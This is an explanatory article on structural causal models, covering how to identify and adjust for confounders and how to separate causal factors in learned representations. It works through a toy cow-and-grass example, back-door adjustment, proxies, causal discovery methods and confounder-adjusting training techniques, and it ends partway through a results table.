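# Structural causal models for finding confounders and separating causal factors in learned representations

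## Causal models, confounders and learned representations

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that records which variables in a system cause which others. Geneticists, economists and statisticians developed these models to work out the effects of treatments and policies when nobody could run an experiment. Machine-learning researchers adopted them because a program that learns from examples picks up whatever predicts the right answer in those examples, including features that have no causal effect on it. An SCM lets a researcher specify the confounder, the common cause that produces such a correlation, and calculate how much of the correlation would remain without it. It also provides a standard for judging the internal variables of a trained program, which often mix properties that are separate in the world.

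The usual illustration is an image classifier (a program that assigns labels to photographs) that recognises cows by grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that detecting grass works on the training photographs, because most photographs of cows show them in pasture. It fails when the cow is somewhere else. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial labelling service on cow photographs. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

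The same paper has better evidence than those two photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 kinds of animal, using pictures from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by passing animals) at ten sites. They then tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others. It got 19% wrong at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. So the surroundings matter a good deal, but other differences between sites, such as lighting and camera angle, probably matter too.

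The problem persists in newer systems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from questions about real images and tested 15 models that handle both images and text. The best model answered 37.1% of the questions correctly, but this figure needs careful interpretation because the benchmark started from questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported that small open models such as Qwen3.5-9B also depend on background, sometimes identifying an object because its usual surroundings are there.

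A causal description adds to a correlation by specifying what would happen if someone intervened. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Perhaps storks bring babies, perhaps babies attract storks, or perhaps something else, such as economic development, affects both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that whenever two variables are statistically dependent, some variable, which may be one of the two, causes both and accounts for all of the dependence. Data on storks and births alone cannot distinguish the three explanations, which differ only in what would happen if a government released more storks. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) treats the cow on the beach similarly, as a sample from a world in which someone has intervened to change the background.

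### Equations, graphs and interventions

In an SCM every variable V_i gets its value from an assignment:

V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the parents of V_i, which are its direct causes in the model. U_i is a noise term covering everything else that affects V_i, and f_i is a fixed function. The noise terms are independent of each other. If an outside factor influences two variables at once, Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires the modeller to add that factor to the model as a variable of its own, even if nobody can measure it.

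A toy model of the cow photographs needs three variables: the place C (farm or beach), grass X (present or absent) and cow Y (present or absent).

C := U_C

X := f_X(C, U_X)

Y := f_Y(C, U_Y)

The equation for grass could use a random number U_X between 0 and 1 and put grass in the picture if U_X is below 0.9 on a farm or below 0.1 on a beach.

The sign ":=" means "takes its value from" and works in only one direction. In *Causal inference in statistics*, a later overview, Pearl shows why ordinary algebra cannot express this direction. If the severity of a symptom is y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, algebra lets us rewrite the equation as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom causes the disease. A graph removes this ambiguity by using an arrow from each parent to its child. It has one node for each variable and no loops. The graph of the cow model is X ← C → Y.

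The graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. An arrow from C to X allows that place may influence grass, by an amount to be estimated from the data. Omitting the arrow from X to Y assumes that grass has no direct influence on whether a cow is there. Pearl notes that observational data cannot confirm such an assumption in isolation, though a whole graph often has consequences that data can contradict. This graph implies that among farm photographs, cows are as common without grass as with it, so the graph is wrong if they are not.

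An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to the value x from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. Laying turf on a beach is an intervention on grass, because the grass is then there regardless of what would normally grow in that place. The equation for cows does not change.

The joint distribution of all the variables in an SCM is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, here P(c, x, y) = P(c) P(x|c) P(y|c). An intervention on grass removes the factor P(x|c) and keeps the other two. This is valid only if the mechanisms are separate, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude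 and temperature differs between them, but the way altitude determines temperature should be nearly the same in both. A model built on that mechanism can therefore be used in both countries.

Three small patterns explain how correlation passes through a causal graph, and two of them behave alike. In a chain, such as rain → grass → milk, rain and milk are correlated, but among farms with equal grass, knowing the rainfall doesn't help predict milk. When two effects share a common cause, or confounder, as in grass ← place → cow, they are also correlated overall but become independent once the place is known.

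Two independent causes of a common effect, or collider, become dependent when we look only at cases with a particular effect. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently. If we know that at least one shows tails and then see that the first shows heads, we know that the second shows tails.

*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) draws a causal graph for pictures of cows and camels in which the animal and the environment both cause the pixels, so the pixels are also a collider. A beige patch might be hide or sand, and evidence that it is sand weakens the evidence for a camel. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, instead draw an arrow from the pixels to the label, reasoning that human annotators look at an image and then choose its label. Much of the disagreement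 comes from the meaning of Y, which is the animal in the first graph and the annotator's label in the second. A modeller has to decide which of these Y represents before drawing a graph.

### Adjusting for the confounder

To estimate the effect of X on Y without running the intervention, a researcher needs to remove the correlation that comes from elsewhere. That correlation travels along back-door paths, which are paths between X and Y with an arrow pointing into X. Pearl's back-door criterion states when a set of variables C is enough to remove it:

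- no variable in C is a descendant of X, that is, an effect of X, direct or indirect;
- C blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there. It also blocks a path that has a collider on it, as long as neither the collider nor any of the collider's effects is in the set. When both conditions hold, the effect of the intervention is

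P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c) P(c)

The formula differs from ordinary conditioning only in how it weights each value of the confounder C. In ordinary conditioning, P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c) P(c|X), so the weights depend on X. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) derives the change in three steps for a classifier of medical images. Cutting the arrow into X does not change how common each value of C is, or how Y responds to X and C together. Once the arrow is gone, C no longer depends on X. The weight P(c|X) therefore becomes P(c), the overall frequency of c, while P(Y|X,c) stays the same.

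Numbers make the difference plain. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs come from farms and half from beaches. Grass appears with probability 0.9 on a farm and 0.1 on a beach. A cow appears with probability 0.8 on a farm and 0.2 on a beach, whether or not there is grass. The expected counts are:

| Place | Grass | Photographs | With a cow | Share with a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | yes | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |
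| Farm | no | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Beach | yes | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Beach | no | 450 | 90 | 0.2 |

Of the 500 photographs with grass, 370 have a cow, so P(cow|grass) = 0.74. Of the 500 without, 130 do, so P(cow|no grass) = 0.26. Grass looks like strong evidence. The adjustment replaces the weights 0.9 and 0.1, which are the shares of farms and beaches among grassy photographs, with 0.5 and 0.5:

P(cow|do(grass)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

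The sum for do(no grass) has the same terms and also comes to 0.5, so adding grass to a scene or removing it has no effect on the cows.

A classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass is right on 740 of these photographs. It finds 360 of the 400 farm cows but only 10 of the 100 beach cows. If a coin toss decides whether each photograph is edited to have grass, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing.

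To use the formula, we need a record of the place for each photograph and data on every combination of place and grass. If farms always had grass, there would be no data on farm cows without it, and the term for farms under do(no grass) would be undefined. It is also unsafe to adjust for every available variable. Pearl gives a graph containing the path X ← W₁ ← Z₁ → Z₃ ← Z₂ → W₂ → Y. This path carries no correlation by default because Z₃ is a collider, but adjusting for Z₃ alone opens the path and creates a spurious association between X and Y along it.

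### Representations and the variational autoencoder

The toy model's variables were named in advance, but a photograph is a grid of pixel values, none of which is labeled "place" or "grass". Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality takes the causal variables as given, and they call the task of discovering them from raw data *causal representation learning*.

A representation is the vector of numbers that a trained model computes from an input on the way to its answer. Each coordinate, or block of coordinates, is a latent variable, which is not observed in the data. Researchers hope the latent variables will correspond to the generative factors, which are the properties of the world that helped to produce an image, such as shape, colour or background. The mixing function is the unknown process that turns those factors into pixels, and learning a good representation amounts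 to undoing it.

Much of the research on separating factors uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. These define a normal distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors z. The VAE samples a vector from this distribution by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. Because the randomness comes only from ε, training can adjust μ and σ using the gradient of the objective. The decoder then takes z and returns a distribution p(x|z) over images, which should give the original image a high probability.

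Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model. That requires an integral over every possible code, which is out of reach for a neural network. The VAE maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound:

ELBO(x) = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the average log-probability of the original image under the decoder, given codes sampled from the encoder. The prior term, on the right, subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's output distribution from a prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution in which all the latent variables are independent. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

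The two terms conflict. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the encoder could send each image to its own narrow, distant point, breaking the space of codes into fragments with nothing useful in between. If the penalty were so strong that every image received the prior itself as its code, z would contain no information about the image.

Researchers who wanted to separate factors started from the prior term. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) reviews six methods that modify the VAE objective to encourage independence. The β-VAE multiplies the prior term by a constant. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation of the latent variables, a measure of how far they are from being jointly independent across the data set. These methods all aim for statistical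 disentanglement, in which the latent variables are independent of one another in the data.

Even that goal is hard to achieve in practice. A VAE samples its codes during training, but users of the trained encoder usually take the mean μ as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that for most of the methods, stronger regularization made the sampled codes less correlated but the means more correlated.

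Locatello and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of "disentangled" in 2018, and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* found none in 2025. The common intuition is that a change in one factor of the world should change one part of the representation. Researchers expected to achieve this by making the parts of the representation independent of each other, which can work when the factors themselves are independent.

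In the cow photographs, grass and cows are not independent. They have a correlation of 0.48 because place causes both. If a representation has one latent variable for grass and another for cows, those variables will also be correlated, so a model trained to make its latent variables independent has to blend the two factors or lose one of them. This problem has led to interest in causal disentanglement, which requires each latent variable to follow one factor and stay the same when someone intervenes to set another factor.

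### Two senses of "identify"

Researchers use the word "identify" in two senses. In the everyday sense, identifying a confounder means spotting it, such as realising that place, not the make of camera, explains the correlation between grass and cows in photos. This takes knowledge of the subject or a search through candidate variables.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions fix its value. Pearl defines a causal effect as identifiable if P(y|do(x)) can be computed uniquely from any distribution of the observed variables that fits the graph and gives every combination of values a nonzero probability. If an effect is not identifiable, more data does not help. Showing that two models give the same distribution of the observed variables but different values for the effect is enough to prove that it is not identifiable.

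The cow example yields such a pair if nobody recorded where the photographs were taken. In the first model, place causes both grass and cows. In the second, place has no effect and grass attracts cows, which appear with probability 0.74 where there is grass and 0.26 where there is none. Both models predict 370 photographs with grass and a cow, 130 with a cow and no grass, and the same numbers for the other two combinations. But P(cow|do(grass)) is 0.5 in the first model and 0.74 in the second. A researcher could therefore correctly suspect that place is a confounder and still be unable to calculate the effect of grass from these photographs.

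We can sometimes estimate the effect of X on Y even when a variable that influences both is unmeasured. Pearl gives a graph in which Z₂ is such a variable, but adjusting for Z₁ and Z₃ is enough because Z₂ influences X only through Z₃.

A representation is identifiable if every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data equally well has the same latent variables, up to harmless changes such as a different order or scale. Matthes, Han and Shen warn in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) that without identifiability, separate training runs may encode incompatible factors, so an interpretation of one run may not hold for another. Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone does not guarantee identifiability, because any set of independent factors has infinitely many thoroughly mixed versions that are also independent and generate exactly the same data. A further constraint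 must therefore come from outside the observations. Matthes and colleagues look for it in how each factor acts on the data, for instance by changing its own set of pixels, which can hold even when the factors are correlated.

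## Where confounding enters a learning problem

The animal, the ground, the light and the camera all affect the pixels that a classifier receives. The graph of a learning task therefore needs a node for the whole input and separate nodes for the factors that produce it. From here on, X is the whole input and Y is the label the model must predict.

### Drawing the graph of a learning task

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, build such a graph around a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. A nurse photographs the retina, and the program returns a probability of disease. Its performance differed across 11 clinics in Thailand. The researchers who studied it there suspected room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of the eye drops that widen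 the pupil. The graph has these nodes:

- X, the photograph, and Y, the disease, which affects the photograph;
- Z, a spurious factor such as lighting, which affects the photograph and correlates with the disease but does not cause it;
- U, a hidden common cause of Z and Y;
- E, the environment, meaning the condition under which someone collected a set of data, here the clinic.

Suppose staff leave the light on for elderly patients, who also have the disease more often. Age is then U, and clinics differ in how many elderly patients they see. The arrows are E → U, Z ← U → Y and Z → X ← Y.

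Wang and Veitch then divide the input into two parts. X⊥ is everything in the photograph, such as a broken blood vessel, that would stay the same if someone changed only Z. X_Z is the rest, such as overall brightness. This definition doesn't require knowing in advance which pixels or features belong to which part.

*Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph with another layer, made up of unobserved generative factors such as texture and shape. The label and the confounders both affect these factors, which produce the input without affecting one another. Researchers who want each latent variable to represent one factor need this layer, because the graph then shows which factors are correlated through the confounders. The layer can often be left out if the only goal is to predict the label reliably.

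### Four sources of spurious association

**A shared cause of label and background** has the graph Z ← U → Y. In the cow photographs the shared cause is place, and in medical images it can be the hospital. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that did worse at outside hospitals, partly because it relied on site-specific signals. The hospital is a confounder if it affects both how an X-ray looks and how many patients have pneumonia. If the data include the hospital, back-door adjustment can remove its influence.

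**When the label causes the features**, a classifier can learn a misleading feature even without a confounder. Liu and colleagues use the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises. Sea turtles live in the sea, so most pictures of them have a blue background, while tortoises appear against many backgrounds. The graph is Y → Z → X, where Y is the species, Z is the background and X is the image. It has no common cause to adjust for, but a classifier that relies on blue will fail on a sea turtle lying on sand. A marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell, which are also effects of the species, so the direction of the arrow doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones. A feature is good if the arrow from species to that feature still holds where people will use the classifier.

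**Selection of the data** produces an association through a collider. If grass and cows each appear independently in half of 1,000 photographs, each of the four combinations has 250 pictures. An editor discards the pictures that show neither. Among the remaining 750, half of the pictures with grass have a cow, and all of the pictures without grass do. The graph is grass → S ← cow, where S records whether the editor kept the picture. An editor who prefers typical scenes could instead produce a positive association.

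Selection is easy to confuse with confounding because both produce a correlation without a causal effect. A confounder creates the correlation in the whole population, and averaging over the confounder's values removes it. Selection creates the correlation only in the sample, where averaging can't remove it because the selection variable S has the same value in every row. Correcting for selection requires either the discarded pictures or an estimate of how likely the editor was to keep each kind of picture, which can be used to give more weight to the kinds less likely to be kept.

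**Knowledge carried over from pre-training** can bring in an association that the new data lack. Many classifiers start from a network already trained on a much larger collection. For example, 20 new photographs might show cows on grass and on sand equally often. If cows and grass usually appeared together in the larger collection, the network may represent both with the same coordinate, and a classifier built on that coordinate will still mistake grass for a cow. Let D be the earlier collection, R the network's features and Ŷ the prediction. The graph is X → R → Ŷ with two more arrows, D → R and D → Ŷ, because the earlier training shaped both the features and the starting point of the classifier. The outcome must be the prediction Ŷ, since the earlier collection doesn't affect which animal is in a new photograph.

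Pre-training also makes it harder to tell whether an environment is new to a model. Behnam and Wang used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and trained on three styles at a time. Ordinary training scored 93.2% when photographs were the unseen style and 37.6% when sketches were. Their network was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the "unseen" photographs resembled its earlier training data.

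### The three canonical graphs

Wang and Veitch proved that only three families of graph are possible if environments differ solely in the distribution of the hidden common cause U. Behnam and Wang treat these families as the candidates a program should choose from. They illustrate this with a hospital data set in which different measurements follow different graphs.

| Graph | Arrows | Same in every environment | Hospital example |
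|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Y → X ← E | P(X⊥ given Y) | Symptoms, which the disease causes |
| Confounded-descendant | X⊥ → Y; U → X⊥ and U → other parts of X | P(Y given X⊥) | Biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis |
| Confounded-outcome | X⊥ → Y → X_Z; U → Y; U → Z → X_Z | P(X⊥) | Vital signs, which respond to the disease and to unobserved severity |

The third column shows why the choice of graph matters. In the anti-causal case, suppose that at every clinic, 90% of patients with retinopathy have visible vessel damage and 10% of other patients do. Damage then implies a 90% chance of retinopathy at a clinic where half of the patients have the disease, but only a 50% chance where one in ten has it. A method that requires a given photograph to imply the same probability of disease at every clinic would therefore impose a condition that vessel damage, the correct feature,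 does not meet.

That rule is correct for the confounded-descendant graph, because the hidden cause U affects Y only through X⊥. Once X⊥ is known, the environment adds no information about Y. In the confounded-outcome graph, U also affects Y directly. Wang and Veitch give the example of a model that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful. People who discuss books may be more cheerful than people who discuss electronics, and this difference affects both the tone of their reviews and how readily they call reviews helpful. Even a model that ignores tone may then need a different prediction rule for each kind of product. Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong kind of stability can increase a model's dependence on the spurious factor.

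Behnam and Wang call the three graphs exhaustive if the learner observes only X, Y and E, with the confounders hidden, and if the environment acts through those confounders without changing the causal relation between X and Y. They argue by cases. Either Y causes X, which is the anti-causal graph, or X causes Y. If X causes Y, the confounder acts either through the features or by a path that bypasses them, which gives the other two graphs. The model has no loops, so the arrows cannot run in both directions, and an unconfounded X → Y is a confounded-descendant graph whose confounder has no influence.

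The list covers fewer cases than "exhaustive" suggests. The argument applies only when there is an arrow between X and Y, so it leaves out an input that records only the background, like the grass in the toy model. None of the three graphs has a node for selection. The anti-causal graph has a direct arrow from E to X, which meets the second condition only if it stands for a path through U and Z. Wang and Veitch draw that path in full. Behnam and Wang exclude feedback loops and systems with several interacting confounders. On PACS, their statistical test rejected an exact fit for all three graphs, whichever style they held out.

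### Looking for a confounder

The search for confounders usually starts with people who know how the data came about. In the Thai clinics, researchers who studied the program in use identified the suspected confounders, such as lighting and worn cameras, which would have been hard to guess from a table of accuracies. Subject knowledge also helps to avoid removing factors that matter. Wang and Veitch point out that changing the colour of a bird in a picture may change its species, so colour is not a harmless background factor there. However, this approach covers only the causes somebody thought of.

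Comparing environments can expose a cause that nobody suspected. Suppose a second collection of cow photographs follows the same equations as the first, but 90% of its pictures come from farms. In the first collection, cows are 48 percentage points more common in pictures with grass than in pictures without. In the second, the gap is 29 points, so something behind the association has changed. If a researcher then splits both collections by place, the gap is zero in every group, which is good evidence that place was responsible.

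The comparison cannot detect a confounder that has the same distribution in every environment, and a changing association may have another explanation, such as the different disease rates in the retinopathy example. Behnam and Wang recommend first checking that the environments differ in P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), by comparing the measured differences with those that appear after shuffling the environment labels. In their simulations, two environments were too few to identify the right graph reliably. They also cite a general limit on the conditional independence tests involved, which is that no such test can control false alarms for every distribution and still detect every kind of dependence.

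### Two proxies for an unseen cause

Sometimes nobody recorded a suspected confounder, but the researcher has measurements that depend on it. For example, the cow photographs might have no recorded location but come with readings from a salt sensor on the camera that tells farm from beach correctly 90% of the time. Adjusting for the sensor reading as if it were the location gives an estimate of 0.65 for P(cow|do(grass)). This is closer to the true value of 0.5 than the unadjusted 0.74, but some confounding remains because the sensor is sometimes wrong.

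A second proxy makes it possible to correct for those errors. Suppose that the camera also recorded sound, and that the presence or absence of waves indicates the place correctly 80% of the time. The calculation for photographs with grass goes as follows:

1. Among those without the sound of waves, 87.8% have a "farm" reading on the salt sensor and 78.4% have a cow.
2. Among those with waves, 65.4% have a "farm" reading and 61.5% have a cow.
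3. So when the share of "farm" readings falls, the share of cows falls by three quarters as much.
4. In the whole collection, the share of "farm" readings is 50%. Going down from 65.4% to 50% lowers the share of cows by another 11.5 points, to 50%.

The result is the correct P(cow|do(grass)), although nobody observed the place. Statisticians call this approach proximal causal inference. It requires that grass and the sound of waves have no influence on the salt reading, that the sound has no link to cows except through place and grass, and that both proxies depend on place. If there are more than two kinds of place, the proxies also need more than two values. The data cannot fully confirm these conditions, so the method replaces the assumption that there is no hidden confounder with assumptions about how the proxies relate to the other variables.

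McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on using machine learning for scientific discovery, shows why such assumptions are unavoidable. A researcher has to know both how good a proxy is and what it is a proxy for. McCormick proves that if the hidden variable is relabelled or reshaped, and the measurement process is changed to match, the distribution of the proxies stays exactly the same, even with noise. The two-proxy calculation avoids this problem only because it doesn't involve recovering the place itself.

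### Why data alone do not settle the graph

Without proxies or several environments, a researcher faces the same ambiguity as with the cow photographs that had no recorded place, which fitted two models with different effects of grass. Two small models show it for continuous measurements. In the first, X causes Y. X is a single measurement here, with a normal distribution, mean 0 and variance 1:

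Y := 0.5 X + noise with variance 0.75

In the second, a hidden variable U with variance 1 drives both, and X has no effect on Y:

X := √0.5 U + noise with variance 0.5

Y := √0.5 U + noise with variance 0.5

If U and all the noise terms are normal, both models give X and Y a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. These values and the means fully determine a joint normal distribution, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the models. Yet setting X to 2 raises the average of Y to 1 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second. A third model in which Y causes X would fit the data equally well.

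McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air causes epidemics. Foul smells predicted disease, and cleaning up often improved health, so more observations of the same kind kept supporting the theory. Germ theory prevailed when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to microbes.

A second environment can supply evidence of that kind for the two small models. Suppose everything feeding into X becomes twice as strong there and nothing else changes. The slope of Y on X stays at 0.5 if X causes Y, but falls to 0.25 if a hidden cause drives both. Non-normal data can also help. When an effect is produced by its cause plus separate noise, that noise is independent of the cause, but a model fitted in the wrong direction often leaves noise that depends on the supposed cause.

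### Algorithms that allow hidden confounders

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the causal graph from a table of measurements. FCI (1995), the classical method that allows hidden confounders, runs many conditional independence tests and returns a class of graphs that fit the results. Two methods from 2026 aim for a more definite answer.

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network of about 139 million parameters entirely on artificial data from SCMs with known graphs. The network takes a table with one column per variable, where some entries may be missing, and returns two matrices. One gives the probability that each variable directly causes each other variable, and the other gives the probability that each pair of variables has a hidden common cause.

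For the second matrix, the network keeps a set of candidate hidden causes and estimates the probability S_ik that candidate k influences variable i. It combines them as

C_ij = 1 − Π_k (1 − S_ik S_jk)

which is high if at least one candidate probably influences both i and j. A correction based on statistics of the pair, such as their correlation, then adjusts the result. The method assumes that the rows are independent samples from an SCM without loops. It also depends on a less visible assumption, that the real system resembles the artificial ones, because the training data serve as the prior wherever the measurements fit several graphs.

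FoundCause does fairly well at finding direct causes. Blöbaum and colleagues tested it on 14 real and semi-synthetic data sets, where it averaged an F1 score of 0.531, compared with 0.516 for the best of 18 rival methods. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method reports, and a perfect score is 1. FoundCause also chose the right causal direction for 78 of 102 real pairs of variables. That benchmark allows only the answers "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", so it does not test whether the network can recognise a hidden common cause.

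The direct tests of that ability gave much weaker results:

| Test | FoundCause | FCI |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data like the training data | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Five semi-synthetic networks with influential variables hidden | 0.152 | 0.202 |
| The 14 data sets with 15% of variables hidden at random | 0.087 | 0.064 |

These are also F1 scores, but for identifying confounded pairs. An F1 of 0.087 means the method misses most confounded pairs, is wrong about most of the pairs it marks, or both. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained the network without the part for detecting hidden causes, its score for direct causes rose from 0.531 to 0.571.

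Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, rely on differences between environments. Their method, LinADMG, takes measurements of the same variables from several environments and returns a graph with two kinds of edge, one for direct causes and one for hidden common causes. It assumes that every effect is linear:

x = Bx + n

Here x is the list of measured variables, the matrix B holds the direct effects, and n holds a noise term for each variable. Hidden causes are part of the noise, so two variables with a common hidden cause have dependent noise terms. B must be the same in all environments, while the noise has to vary. The method has three steps:

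1. A representation-learning algorithm uses the variation between environments to recover the noise terms, up to their order and scale.
2. Because the graph has no loops, only one ordering matches each noise term to its own variable. Fixing the order and scale gives B, and with it the direct causes.
3. The method computes n = x − Bx and tests each pair of noise terms. If two are dependent, their variables share a hidden cause.

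Xu and colleagues prove that steps 1 and 2 find all the direct causes if the noise terms are recoverable, and that step 3 then reports no false hidden causes, though it can miss real ones. If one noise term is U₁ + U₂ and the other is U₁ − U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with equal variance, the two influences cancel and the noise terms are independent. Recovering the full graph therefore requires assuming that no such cancellation occurs. The method also assumes no selection. Unlike earlier methods that recover the full graph, it works with normally distributed noise and allows a pair to have both a direct effect and a hidden common cause.

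On artificial linear data, the versions of LinADMG generally beat older methods when the environments differed in the way each version assumes. One version, which assumes that some noise terms are switched off in each environment, did worse when they were not.

Xu and colleagues' most realistic test used a simulator built from a real assembly line, with 18 environments of 5,000 samples each. They did not test the method on purely real data. In the main comparison, 17 variables remained visible, with 25 direct effects and 54 confounded pairs among them. The two versions they tried scored 0.000 and 0.085 for direct causes and 0.554 and 0.576 for hidden ones. Marking all 136 pairs of variables as confounded would score 0.57 for hidden causes, about the same as either version.

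When Xu and colleagues replaced the simulator's nonlinear relationships with linear ones and kept the same graph, the better version reached 0.508 for direct causes and 0.800 for hidden ones. Much of the failure therefore came from assuming linearity, and a researcher with real measurements cannot make that assumption true. For images and text, where even the variables are unknown at the start, the graph still depends largely on what people know about how the data arose.

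## Adjusting for a confounder during training

The back-door sum for the cow photographs needed only a four-row table, but whole images vary too much to list in a table. Researchers therefore use a neural network to estimate P(Y|X,c) and build the average over c into the network.

If someone had recorded the place of every photograph, adjusting for place would take two stages. The network would first learn P(Y|X,c) from photographs paired with their own places. To classify a new photograph, it would then pair the photograph with every place and take the back-door average of the predictions.

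The confounder is usually not recorded, so the common design uses a confounder dictionary, a list of vectors c₁, …, c_n meant to represent its possible values. A layer near the end of the network combines the image's features with each vector, computes a prediction for each combination and averages the predictions. Training compares this average with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Two computer vision methods from 2020 established this design.

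### Pre-trained knowledge as the confounder

In few-shot learning, a classifier learns new classes from only a few labelled pictures of each, often one or five. The simplest approach freezes a network pre-trained on other classes and trains a small classifier on its features. In *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a stronger pre-trained network raised average accuracy but lowered it for test pictures unlike the labelled ones. In one task, most of the labelled dogs were on yellow grass, and the classifier mistook lions on yellow grass for dogs. They argue that a stronger network represents familiar features such as grass and colour more reliably than the new animals, so the classifier depends more on those features.

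Their graph has four nodes: the pre-trained knowledge D, the picture's features R, a description M of those features in terms of the earlier knowledge, and the prediction Y. The arrows are D → R, D → M ← R and R → Y ← M, which leaves the back-door path R ← D → M → Y. Adjusting for D requires dividing it into strata, the values over which the sum runs. Yue and colleagues tried three divisions, with equal weight for every stratum:

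- **Feature groups.** They split the network's features, 512 in the smaller network, into equal groups, for example eight groups of 64. The classifier makes a prediction from each group, leaving out features that are almost zero for that picture, and averages the predictions.
- **Pre-training classes.** For each class in the earlier data, they take the average feature vector of its pictures and multiply it by the probability that the new picture belongs to that class. The classifier receives the picture's own features with the average of these vectors appended.
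- **Both.** They apply the feature groups to the extended vector.

Training computes the averaged prediction for each labelled picture, measures its error and updates the classifier. The table gives the accuracy in percent on 2,000 tasks from miniImageNet, a standard collection, using the smaller of two pre-trained networks. Each task has five classes, with one labelled picture per class. The 95% margins of error are about half a percentage point.

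| Adjustment | Linear classifier | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Feature groups | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Pre-training classes | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| Both | 60.1 | 62.3 |

Across all the simple classifiers, networks and data sets, the combined version added an average of 3.58 points with one labelled picture per class and 1.15 points with five. With one labelled picture, a measure of the extent to which the linear classifier's most influential pixels lay on the object rose less, from 25.2% to 26.7%.

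These gains do not show that the method removes confounding. Every picture in a task passes through the same pre-trained network, so D has a single value, and a constant cannot produce a correlation within the data. The feature groups and classes are parts of that one value, not alternative values like farm and beach, which apply to different pictures.

### Scene context as the confounder

*Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same formula to assigning a class to every pixel in a picture. Labelling the pixels of one picture by hand takes about an hour and a half, so researchers often have only a list of the objects in each picture. They train a classifier on these lists, find the pixels that contributed most to each label, expand them into rough masks and train a segmentation network on the masks. The masks are inaccurate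 when objects usually appear together. If most horses in the data have riders, the classifier can label the pictures correctly without distinguishing horse from rider, so the boundary between them in the masks is unclear.

The method, called CONTA, treats the typical arrangement of objects in a scene as a confounder C. The graph is C → X, C → M ← X and X → Y ← M, where M is the context specific to one image. Since nobody recorded C, the researchers represent it by one average mask for each class. They need masks to compute these averages, so CONTA alternates between the two:

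1. Train the classifier on the image features together with M, which is empty in the first round.
2. Use the classifier to produce rough masks.
3. Train the segmentation network on the rough masks and use it to predict a cleaner mask for each training picture.
4. Average the predicted masks within each class. For each picture, compute a new M as a weighted sum of these averages, with larger weights for those that match the picture's own mask. Return to step 1.

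Zhang and colleagues added CONTA to four existing methods and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark with 20 object classes. Each score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes and given as a percentage.

| Existing method | Alone | With CONTA |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| DSRG | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| IRNet | 63.0 | 65.3 |
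| SEAM | 64.3 | 66.1 |

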